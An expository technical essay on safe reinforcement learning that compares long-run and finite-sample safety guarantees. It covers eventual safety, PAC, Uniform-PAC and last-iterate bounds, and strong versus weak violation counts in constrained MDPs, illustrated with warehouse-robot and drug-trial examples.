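# Long-run and finite-sample safety guarantees for learning agents

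## How does a long-run safety guarantee differ from a finite-sample one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that it tries to accumulate. The history is the record of observations, actions and rewards so far, and the policy is the rule that uses the history to choose the next action. Some actions cause harm, but the agent does not know which ones at the start, and often it can find out whether an action is dangerous only by taking it.

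Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use the word "guarantee" for two different kinds of theorem about how much harm a learning agent can do. Under a long-run guarantee (also called eventual or asymptotic), the agent is safe from some time onward, with no bound on when that time comes. A finite-sample guarantee holds over a stated number of steps, or after a stated number of observations. It has a failure probability, usually written δ (delta), which is the maximum probability that the guarantee turns out false.

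A catastrophe is a harm that no later good behaviour can offset. A trap is a set of situations that the agent cannot leave. An ergodic environment has no traps. The agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can undo every mistake. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms assume ergodicity. This assumption fails in many real applications because an agent cannot recover on its own from a catastrophic action. Regret is the total reward a learner loses relative to a chosen comparison policy. It need not track harm.

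Suppose a warehouse robot crosses a building once a minute. It can take a long route on which it is known never to hit anyone, or an untested shortcut that saves time. On each trip through the shortcut, it hits someone with an unknown probability *p*.

### The two statements in symbols

Write $U_t = 1$ if the agent causes harm at step $t$, and $U_t = 0$ if it does not. The eventual guarantee is

$$P(\exists\, T \;\; \forall\, t > T:\; U_t = 0) = 1.$$

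In words: with probability 1 there is a time after which every step is safe. The finite-sample guarantee for the first $n$ steps is

$$P(\forall\, t \le n:\; U_t = 0) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

or: with probability at least 1 − δ, every step up to $n$ is safe.

Apart from the δ, the two guarantees differ in the order of their quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"). In the eventual guarantee, $T$ is chosen last, after the environment and the whole infinite run are fixed, so it may differ between environments and even between runs in the same environment. In a finite-sample guarantee, $n$ and δ are fixed first, and the inequality must then hold in every environment that the theorem covers.

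An agent that does harm at each of its first $N$ steps and never again satisfies the eventual guarantee with $T = N$. This holds however large $N$ is, because the guarantee places no limit on $N$. For the robot, $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ would mean a collision every minute for almost two years. The same agent breaks every finite-sample guarantee of the form above at step one.

In a sense, the eventual guarantee also yields a numerical bound. The probability of no harm after step $n$ never decreases as $n$ grows, and under the eventual guarantee it tends to 1. So for any δ there is some $n$ after which the agent causes no further harm with probability at least 1 − δ. But this $n$ depends on the environment, which nobody knows.

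Suppose the robot uses the short cut until its first collision and then avoids it forever. If the collision probability on each trip, $p$, is above zero, the robot will collide exactly once with probability 1, so the rule is eventually safe whatever the value of $p$. The chance that the robot is still using the short cut after $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. It takes 459 trips to be 99% sure that the collision has happened if $p$ is one in a hundred, and about 4.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. For any $n$, there is a $p$ small enough that the collision has very probably not happened yet. A finite-sample version of the guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption, such as a known minimum collision rate for dangerous short cuts.

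An eventual guarantee, which says only that failures occur finitely many times, rules nothing out for a catastrophe that can happen at most once. If the first collision destroys the robot, for example, every agent satisfies the guarantee, including one that drives into a wall on its first trip.

Some long-run results are weaker than the eventual guarantee. A theorem may show only that the constraint violation, the amount by which the agent exceeds a safety limit, tends to zero. If the violation at step $t$ is $1/t$, for example, it tends to zero, but the agent still exceeds the limit at every step. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on a model for the continual monitoring of AI risk, proves a result of this type and explicitly warns that the result does not imply that violations end after a finite time.

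*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives standard definitions of both kinds of guarantee. An algorithm converges asymptotically if its policies approach the optimum with probability 1, and it is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it finds a near-optimal policy with high confidence within a finite number of iterations. Even the PAC guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, and places no limit on the steps it takes while learning. Unsafe steps are harmless in a simulator but can do considerable damage in a real warehouse.

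Many published methods guarantee safety only after learning has converged. Wachi and colleagues mark each algorithm in their survey according to whether it is guaranteed to be safe during training, after convergence, both or neither. Constrained policy optimization, one of the best-known methods, has neither mark, and many others have only the mark for convergence. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) object in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that an algorithm that converges to the best policy under a safety constraint is safe only asymptotically, with no guarantee while it learns. Proposals for advanced AI also distinguish the two kinds of guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents "safety in the limit" as a baseline in an appendix, while its main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous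 system.

### What a finite record can refute

Computer scientists who verify programs drew this distinction decades ago, using the terms safety and liveness. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If an execution violates it, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, every sequence outside the property has a finite opening stretch whose continuations all lie outside it too. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls this stretch a bad prefix. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, and every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

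A robot's trips can be recorded as an endless string of zeros and ones, with 1 for a collision. "Always safe" is the set containing only the string of all zeros. A 1 at any position refutes it, whatever the robot does later, so "always safe" is a safety property. "Eventually always safe" is the set of strings with only finitely many ones. No finite record can refute it, because even a million ones in a row could be followed by zeros for ever. No finite record can confirm it either, because a million trips without a collision might be followed by endless collisions. In the vocabulary of verification, an eventual *safety* guarantee is therefore a *liveness* property, which can confuse people reading across the two fields.

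If the guarantee specifies when collisions must stop, it becomes a safety property again. For example, a collision on trip 1,001 would violate "No collision after trip 1,000". A finite-sample theorem may well take this form, with a burn-in (an opening period in which the agent is allowed to be unsafe). The burn-in can be very bad, but its length is stated, so an inspector can check it.

A finite-sample guarantee with a failure probability can still be tested, but the test needs more than one robot. If δ is 0.01, one robot's collision does not strictly refute the guarantee, because each run may fail with probability up to 0.01. But if the guarantee is true, the chance that ten or more of a hundred independent robots collide within the covered period is less than one in ten million, so ten collisions would be overwhelming evidence against it. The eventual guarantee has no such test, because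 it is consistent with any number of robots colliding throughout any finite period.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot never hits anybody and eventually settles on the fastest route" combines the two, and each half needs a different kind of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) gave this link between property and proof method a formal basis. The learning literature mostly follows the same split. Some methods keep the agent within reach of a known safe region at every step, which is an invariant. Others shrink a list of suspect actions until no dangerous one is left.

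### Guarantees of intermediate strength

Several other guarantees fall between "safe eventually" and "almost certainly never unsafe". The table orders them by how much early protection they give. Here $v_t$ is the size of the violation at step $t$, and $C$ is a stated constant.

| Guarantee | In symbols | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing violations | $v_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | Some violation at every step, for ever |
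| Eventual safety | $P(\sum_t U_t < \infty) = 1$ | Any number of harmful steps, then none |
| Finite expected number of unsafe steps | $E[\sum_t U_t] \le C$ | About $C$ harmful steps, possibly all at the start |
| Chance limit at each step | $P(U_t = 1) \le \delta$ for every $t$ | A steady trickle, up to $\delta n$ harmful steps expected in $n$ |
| Whole-run limit | $P(\text{any } U_t = 1) \le \delta$ | Anything at all, in a fraction δ of runs |

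Not every guarantee in this order implies the ones above it. Each of the top three does, and the whole-run limit implies the limit at each step. But a limit at each step does not imply eventual safety, because an agent with an independent 0.1% chance of harm at every step will keep doing harm forever, though rarely. A limit at each step does protect at step one, which neither eventual safety nor a bounded expected number does.

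A finite expected number of unsafe steps is a stronger guarantee than eventual safety. It implies that the number of unsafe steps is finite with probability 1, but the reverse does not hold. For example, an agent might take 2 unsafe steps with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The total is always finite, but its average is infinite because each case adds 1 to the sum. A stated bound on the expected number also limits the probability of many unsafe steps. If the expected number is at most 5, the probability of 50 or more is at most 1/10.

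Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, show how to get such a constant. In their basic setting, the agent has several options and no choice has lasting consequences, as with a robot choosing among short cuts. They count *exposure*, the number of times the agent picks an unsafe option, whether or not harm follows. In the strictest version, an option is unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm, and the agent, like the robot, drops an option the first time it does. An option with harm rate $\mu_a$ then lasts $1/\mu_a$ trials on average, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe options.

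With three dangerous short cuts whose collision rates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the sum is 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 trips. Nearly all of it comes from the least dangerous route, because its danger takes the longest to detect. Over all those trips there are at most three collisions, one for each route. The theorem does not establish whether three collisions are tolerable, which depends on the warehouse. Castellano and colleagues accept that some harm in training is unavoidable in their setting, since the agent has no prior knowledge.

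The bound has a practical defect, which the 2020 paper already noted: it depends on harm rates that nobody knows. One repair is to assume a known lower limit $\mu_{low}$ on the harm rate of every unsafe option. If the agent also keeps trying all the remaining options evenly, the expected time until it has found all $M$ unsafe options among $K$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{low}}\bigl(M + (K - M)\log(M+1)\bigr).$$

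For ten short cuts, three of them dangerous with collision rates of at least 1% each, the bound is about 1,270 trips. Multiplying it by $1 + \log(1/\delta)$ gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, which is roughly 7,100 trips at δ = 0.01. The rule could not have this finite-sample guarantee without the assumption.

The other repair is to tolerate a small harm rate μ and look for options that exceed it. One collision no longer proves that an option is unsafe, so the agent runs a sequential test adapted from a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. For each option, it compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is μ with the hypothesis that it is a somewhat lower value, μ − ε. After every trial, it updates the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, and it discards the option once this logarithm reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, where α is the tolerated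 chance of discarding a good option.

With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each collision adds 0.69 to the score, each uneventful trip takes off 0.05, and the threshold is 2.30. A fourth collision within the first dozen trips is enough to close a route. The test has no verdict of "safe": it can only go on or discard. Castellano and colleagues prove that it discards every unsafe option with probability 1, and that the expected number of trials before it does so is at most

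$$1 + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu, \mu-\varepsilon)},$$

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell the two harm rates apart. For the values above this is about 112 trials, and on a route whose collision rate is just over the limit, 112 trials mean around 11 collisions.

Narrowing the slack ε from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the bound from 112 trials to about 910. Widening it speeds up detection but leaves the test inconclusive for more options, because there is no firm guarantee for harm rates between μ − ε and μ. In 2020, Castellano and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 options, in which the number of unsafe trials rose and then levelled off once the test had removed every unsafe option. A minority of the unsafe options needed more trials than the bound. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the average, but it shows why an average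 gives limited protection to the people present during a particular run.

Regret has no comparable constant, because the number of inferior trials needed to find the best option grows without limit, though slowly. Finding the unsafe options takes a finite number of trials in expectation. Castellano and colleagues give this difference as their main reason for treating safety as a separate and easier learning problem.

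Finite-sample guarantees are harder to obtain when actions have lasting consequences. An action may do no damage now but lead to a state from which damage will eventually be possible whatever the agent does next. Castellano and colleagues extend their bound to this case, where it grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the longest delay before damage can show. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 5 steps and non-zero transition probabilities of at least 0.1, the bound is about 144,000 samples. They acknowledge that it is loose. A larger limitation is that the agent must be able to sample any state and action it chooses, which is possible in a simulator but not after the agent has entered a state it can't escape.

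### Safety per step and safety over a whole run

An expected count doesn't show how likely harm is at the first step, so when even a single harm matters, one wants a limit on probabilities. That limit can apply to each time separately or to all times together, and the two guarantees differ enormously. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) contrast them in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*. In many control methods, the designer requires, for every time $t$, that the probability of no collision *at time t* be at least 1 − δ. Their own definition changes the order of the quantifiers by moving "for every $t$" inside the probability, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at *every* time.

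Suppose a system is safe with probability 0.999 at each step and the steps are independent. The chance of 10,000 safe steps in a row is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.005%. So if a robot makes a trip a minute and has a 99.9% chance of hitting nobody on each trip, it will almost certainly hit somebody within a week.

If collisions on different trips aren't independent, the risk over a whole run can be lower or higher than independence would imply. If one robot in a thousand has a hidden fault that makes it collide on every trip, the risk of a collision is 0.1% on each trip and also 0.1% over the whole run. If a robot instead collides on exactly one of its first 1,000 trips, chosen at random, the risk on each trip is still at most 0.1%, but a collision during the run is certain. A per-trip limit of 0.1% is therefore compatible with any whole-run risk from 0.1% to 100% over 10,000 trips.

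Koller and colleagues cover an unlimited number of steps with one fixed δ. They assume a statistical model whose error bars are correct at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and a backup controller that keeps the system safe from within a known region. If the error bars are correct, no step fails, so the probability of any failure is at most δ no matter how many steps the agent takes. A finite-sample guarantee that holds at all times at once is called an anytime guarantee.

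When failures have no shared cause, the usual way to bound the risk over a whole run is Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. It doesn't require the events to be independent. Wachi and colleagues use it to show that limiting the sum of the per-step risks is a conservative way to limit the whole-run risk. For example, keeping the risk at each step below one in a million keeps the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%. In the 0.999 example, where the risk at each step is 0.001, the inequality only shows that the whole-run risk is at most 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

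The same sum appears in the theorems for learning agents. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps chosen to respect a safety constraint. Over $K$ updates, every policy along the way stays close to the limit with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the failure probability of one update. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), which studies an earlier version of the method, gives a similar bound of $1 - 2qH\delta$ for $q$ constraints over $H$ updates.

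Offsetting this erosion takes relatively few extra trial episodes per update, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar\delta$. Keeping the overall risk at 1% while going from 100 updates to 10,000 requires a $\bar\delta$ a hundred times smaller, which raises the episodes per update by less than half under the formula of Mestres and colleagues.

In the work of Mestres and colleagues, the guarantee is that, with that probability, every policy respects its limit, or nearly so. The limit may itself be a chance of collision per episode. If the limit is 1% and training consists of 100 updates of 1,000 episodes each, an agent that sits exactly at its limit throughout will collide about 1,000 times without violating the guarantee. These collisions are harmless for robots that train in simulation, as the humanoid and the drone in that paper did.

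Limits on averages are looser than either kind of probability limit. Much of the literature caps the *expected* total cost of an episode, and Koller and colleagues object that such a cap can allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next meets a cap of 1 per episode. Averaging over time can hide violations too. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) replace a chance constraint with the average, over all steps, of the probability of being in a safe state, because ordinary learning algorithms can handle an average. They note that a high average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Like the agent with $N$ harmful steps, a robot that is certain to collide on its first nine trips out of 1,000, and never collides afterwards, still scores an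 average of 0.991. They therefore tighten the limit on the average enough that the original constraint holds up to a chosen time.

The whole-run limit also has a fault, because it counts a run as failed after one violation and ignores what happens afterwards. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that if failed runs have a low cost, minimising cost leads the controller to fail as often as the limit permits. In the simplest test environment, the average cost was 0.96 for runs that broke the constraint and 16.38 for runs that kept it. When the researchers changed the objective to count only the performance of safe runs, the average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs barely changed, at 16.23.

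## How much harm can a learner do while its regret bound holds?

Many finite-sample theorems about learning agents are regret bounds. They usually divide a run into episodes, each a single attempt at the task from start to finish, such as one trip by the warehouse robot or the treatment of one patient. Regret here is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$, so that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. Researchers often bound the total constraint violation in the same way.

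Suppose a theorem bounds an agent's total violation after $K$ episodes by $10\sqrt{K}$. As $K$ grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the bound rises from 1,000 units to 10,000, even though the bound on the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the units are injuries in a warehouse, the total matters to the people who work there.

The bound also leaves open how the violation is spread over episodes. A total of 1,000 units over 10,000 episodes could be 0.1 units in every episode, or 1 unit in each of 1,000 episodes, or a single disaster of 1,000 units. (For this reason, some work on catastrophes multiplies the results of successive steps instead of adding them.)

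The bound also does little to limit when harm occurs. If one episode can do at most 1 unit of harm and the bound holds at every $K$ at once, the agent can do maximum harm in each of the first 100 episodes, the bound's burn-in, because $10\sqrt{K}$ is at least $K$ for every $K$ up to 100. Unused allowance accumulates, so a longer safe record allows a longer run of harm afterward. After 10,000 safe episodes, the agent could do maximum harm in each of the next 1,051 without breaking the bound. After a million, it could do so in each of the next 10,050.

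### Counting mistakes by size

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, illustrate the problem using a program that learns which drug treatment to give. A doctor would want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent mild side effects, but regret adds both into one number. To separate them, let $\Delta_k$ be the shortfall in episode $k$, and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes in the infinite run with $\Delta_k > \varepsilon$.

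A regret bound that grows with time, however slowly, puts no limit on $N_\varepsilon$. Dann and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that gives every patient the best treatment, except that it treats one patient badly each time the bound has grown enough to allow another mistake. If the bound is $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ patients and each bad treatment adds 1 unit of regret, the algorithm mistreats patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 patients and 1,000 of the first million. In the problems they study, $\sqrt{T}$ is also the best growth rate that any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. So even an algorithm with an optimal regret bound can give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

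That algorithm is artificial, but some standard ones also never stop making mistakes. An "optimistic" algorithm chooses the action with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty. In many of these algorithms the bonus is roughly $\sqrt{\log(T)/n}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes so far and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action. The bonus therefore grows even when the action isn't tried. For an action with 100 trials, it is 0.30 after 10,000 episodes and 0.43 after 100 million. Eventually the bonus is large enough for the algorithm to try the action again, and this happens infinitely often.

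An older alternative to regret is the form of PAC guarantee that limits mistakes during learning. The designer picks one ε in advance, and the theorem guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes larger than ε, $N_\varepsilon$, is at most some number $F$, which may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and the size of the problem. Smaller mistakes don't count, so an agent whose shortfall is just above ε/2 in every episode can satisfy the guarantee forever. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they have a policy within ε of the best. The guarantee also counts a fatal mistake the same as one that barely exceeds ε.

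Their own proposal, Uniform-PAC, applies the limit to all sizes of mistake at once:

$$P\bigl(\exists\, \varepsilon > 0:\; N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta))\bigr) \le \delta.$$

If $F$ is $100/\varepsilon^2$, for example, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 10,000 episodes have a shortfall above 0.1 and at most 400 have a shortfall above 0.5. The agent also converges to the best policy, because only finitely many episodes can have a shortfall above any given ε.

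A uniform-PAC guarantee caps the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε at $F$, for every ε. It can also give a regret bound of the usual $\sqrt{K}$ order. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the regret after $K$ episodes is of the order of the integral of $\min(K, F)$ over all values of ε. With $F = 100/\varepsilon^2$ and a largest possible shortfall of 1, the integral is 19,900 units after a million episodes.

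Dann and colleagues achieve this by changing the bonus in the optimistic algorithm. They replace $\log T$ with a term that depends on $\log\log n$, so the bonus for an action doesn't change while the algorithm isn't taking that action. The algorithm can then permanently stop taking a bad action. The resulting cap is finite but large. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives about 4 million episodes with a shortfall above 1, a tenth of the maximum, if we set the constant factor to 1 and leave out the logarithms.

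### The price of giving up on an action

Dropping an action for good is also risky, because it may be the best one. Suppose that drug A cures 55% of patients, that drug B cures either 50% or 60%, and that if B is the worse drug, the algorithm has a 99% chance of giving it to no more than 20 patients in total. By the likelihood argument of Dann and colleagues, any sequence of up to 20 results from B is at least $0.8^{20}$ times as likely when B is the better drug as when it is the worse one. The algorithm therefore has at least a 1.1% chance of abandoning B when B is better. Every later patient then has a 5-percentage-point lower chance of being cured, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

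They conclude that no algorithm can have both a finite cap on the number of mistakes of every size and sublinear *expected* regret in all such problems. Uniform-PAC can provide the cap because its regret bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, and in the remaining runs the agent may keep choosing the wrong drug forever.

Which is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If B is merely a little less effective, endless but ever rarer retrials do little harm, while settling on the wrong drug leaves every later patient slightly worse off. If B may be lethal, endless retrials are worse. A safety rule like that of Castellano and colleagues avoids them because it can discard a dangerous option without checking whether it was also the most rewarding.

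### Bad decisions late in a run

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad treatments an algorithm gives, but not when it gives them. If the limit is 400 and the algorithm has already given 399, it can still give the last one to the ten-millionth patient. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection. It argues that patients in a clinical trial should get better treatments as the data accumulate, and that a Uniform-PAC algorithm can still use a very bad policy at some late, finite time.

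They propose to limit the shortfall in every round separately:

$$P\bigl(\forall\, t:\; \Delta_t \le F(\delta, t)\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $F$ shrinks like a power of $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. Each round has its own limit, so low regret in early rounds no longer leaves the agent room for more regret later. Liu and colleagues prove that this "uniform last-iterate" guarantee implies Uniform-PAC, and that no $F$ that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$ can hold in every problem.

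Elimination algorithms reach that rate, up to logarithmic factors. They try actions from a list of candidates and permanently remove an action once there is enough evidence that another is better. They remove the worst actions first because larger differences take fewer trials to detect.

The usual optimistic algorithms can't match this. One of them, lil'UCB, has a nearly optimal Uniform-PAC guarantee, but Liu and colleagues construct problems with two actions and deterministic rewards in which its shortfall at some late round is of order $t^{-1/4}$. At a million rounds, $t^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03, while $t^{-1/2}$ is 0.001.

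The guarantee still leaves early rounds unprotected and shifts harm onto the first patients. For a standard elimination algorithm with two actions, the limit is proportional to $\sqrt{2\log(2t/\delta)/t}$. With a constant factor of 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit exceeds the largest possible shortfall, 1, for the first 16 rounds and takes about 2,600 rounds to fall below 0.1.

Tasks with several steps also pose a computational problem. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of all deterministic policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are $4^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{60}$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

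A more practical safeguard is a policy certificate, a bound on the policy's shortfall in the next episode, computed from the data so far. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the tolerable level. This could catch a late relapse before it happens. It doesn't help much at the beginning, when data is scarce and certificates are large, unless something else can act in the agent's place.

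### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

A robot that takes the short cut and sometimes hits people may earn more reward than one that doesn't, so researchers often state the safety requirement separately, in a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A policy is safe if the *expected* total of each cost over an episode is within its limit.

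Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode $k$, and let $L$ be the limit. There are two ways to count the violation over a run:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - L) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - L).$$

Under the weak count, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. But as Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) remark in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't make up for having crashed the vehicle into a wall. Suppose an agent alternates between exceeding the limit by 0.1 and staying 0.1 below it. After 10,000 episodes its weak violation is zero, although 5,000 episodes were unsafe. Its strong violation is 500, and after a million episodes it is 50,000.

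Primal-dual methods, a popular family of algorithms, tend to alternate like this too. They train the policy on its reward minus a weighted cost. When the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the weight, which pushes the cost down. Once the cost is below the limit, the algorithm lowers the weight and the cost rises again. The average over many such cycles approaches a safe optimum, but the individual policies may keep oscillating around it.

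Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that every existing bound for such methods in their setting used the weak count. Citing work from 2020, they attribute this to the oscillation itself, not to a weakness in the proofs. Algorithms based on linear programming already had bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$ on the strong count, but they can require a lot of computation in large problems.

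The 2023 algorithm adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which stops the policy from swinging around the limit. Its strong violation is of order $\sqrt{K}$, but the designer must supply a policy that is strictly within the limit and must know by what margin. The algorithm first repeats this safe policy until it has learned enough about the environment to explore, so violations can start only after this phase. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the margin. In the small problem above, if any state can follow any other, it is on the order of 4 million episodes for a margin of 1 and 16 million for a margin of 0.5.

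The 2024 paper assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists, and its updates take less computation. Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding terms that penalise large Lagrange multipliers and reward randomness in the policy. They prove that the strong violation is at most of order $K^{0.93}$.

In simulations on random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, where high rewards went with high costs, the ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the damped version settled down. Changing the ordinary algorithm's learning rate made it swing faster or slower but did not make the swings smaller. The ordinary algorithm scored better on the weak count, so choosing between the two by that measure would have meant picking the one that stayed unsafe.

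### What "safe in most episodes" means

Müller and colleagues describe their algorithm as approximately safe in most episodes. This claim follows from the strong count but not from the weak count. If the total violation under the strong count is at most $V$, then at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more, so the share of such episodes tends to zero when $V$ is sublinear.

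For the bound of $10\sqrt{K}$ and an excess of 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

| Episodes | Most that can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

In the first row, the bound allows every episode to be unsafe. In later rows, the share of episodes that can be unsafe falls, but the number keeps rising. "Most episodes" therefore describes a proportion over a long run, and we can't infer from it whether the next episode will be safe.

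With an exponent of 0.93, the burn-in is very long. Even if the constant factor is 1, the bound allows every episode to exceed the limit by 0.1 until there have been more than 100 trillion episodes, which would take the robot well over a hundred million years at one trip a minute. Müller and colleagues believe that a better analysis could tighten the bound, and the algorithm did much better in their simulations than the bound guarantees. But they had tuned its settings by experiment, and they report that with the theorem's settings it takes many episodes to see any benefit. The good results are therefore evidence about how the method performs on small problems, and the theorem adds very little to that evidence for runs of practical length.

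The algorithm can remove a small excess by aiming at a slightly stricter limit than the real one, so that a policy that narrowly misses its target is still safe. The share of episodes that break the real limit then also tends to zero. The algorithm can't guarantee safety in *every* episode without further assumptions about the environment.

### "Zero violation" after an estimation phase

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger-sounding claim that its algorithm has zero violation on the strong count. The algorithm is for agents that must balance several goals, such as speed and energy use, under safety constraints. If the designer supplies a strictly safe policy and its costs, the claim covers every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. If nobody knows a safe policy, the claim covers only the episodes after an initial estimation phase,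 in which the agent has to find one.

During this phase, one learning rule chooses policies and tries to reduce a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts the weight towards the constraints that the agent is meeting least well. The phase ends once the observed costs have stayed far enough below their limits, in total, to rule out luck. If it lasts $t_s$ episodes and the violation in one episode can't exceed $d$, the total violation over the whole run is at most

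$$d \times t_s.$$

This is a worst-case count, in which every episode of the phase is as unsafe as possible. Li and colleagues call the total violation "constant" because it doesn't grow with the length of the run. For a limit on the total cost of an episode, $d$ is the number of steps. In the small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with a best achievable safety margin of 1, their formula for the length of the phase gives about 4 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound on the harm is 40 million units. Halving the margin quadruples both figures.

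The phase has a stopping rule that the agent can check, so an operator can tell when it has ended, which an eventual guarantee doesn't allow. But thephase's length depends on the safety margin, which nobody knows beforehand in this case, so the operator can't predict how much harm will occur.

Even in the easier case, where a safe policy is available, an algorithm with zero violations can run unsafe policies. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one, with odds set to keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 2, the safe policy costs 1, and a new policy could cost as much as 10. In the first episode, the algorithm runs the safe policy with probability 8/9 and the new one with probability 1/9. The expected cost is at most 2, so the strong count is zero for that episode. But in one run out of nine, the agent starts with a policy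 whose expected cost may be five times the limit. The strong count doesn't let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but it does average over the random choice of policy within each episode. A safe policy that might have been chosen can therefore offset the unsafe one that was.

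## Why do asymptotically optimal agents fall into traps?

Regret includes every reward that an agent loses, even those that a trap has put permanently out of reach. Asymptotic optimality is a long-run goal that excludes those losses. It requires only that an agent's expected future reward approach the best attainable from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap can be asymptotically optimal. Most of the theory of asymptotic optimality belongs to general reinforcement learning, which assumes so little about the environment that situations may never repeat and there may be traps.

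### Optimal from the agent's current position

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. The value $V^\pi(h_{<t})$ of a policy π is its expected future reward from that point on, with nearer rewards counting for more and the scale set so that the largest possible value is 1. $V^*(h_{<t})$ is the value of the best policy from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them,

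$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both values in the formula start from the same history. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.5 per trip on the long route, falls down a lift shaft on its tenth trip and earns nothing afterwards. From the bottom of the shaft, the best policy also earns nothing, so the gap is zero from then on and the robot is behaving optimally. Yet its regret against a robot that stayed on the long route is about 500,000 after a million trips. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately entered a "hell" it couldn't leave. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms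 in environments with traps.

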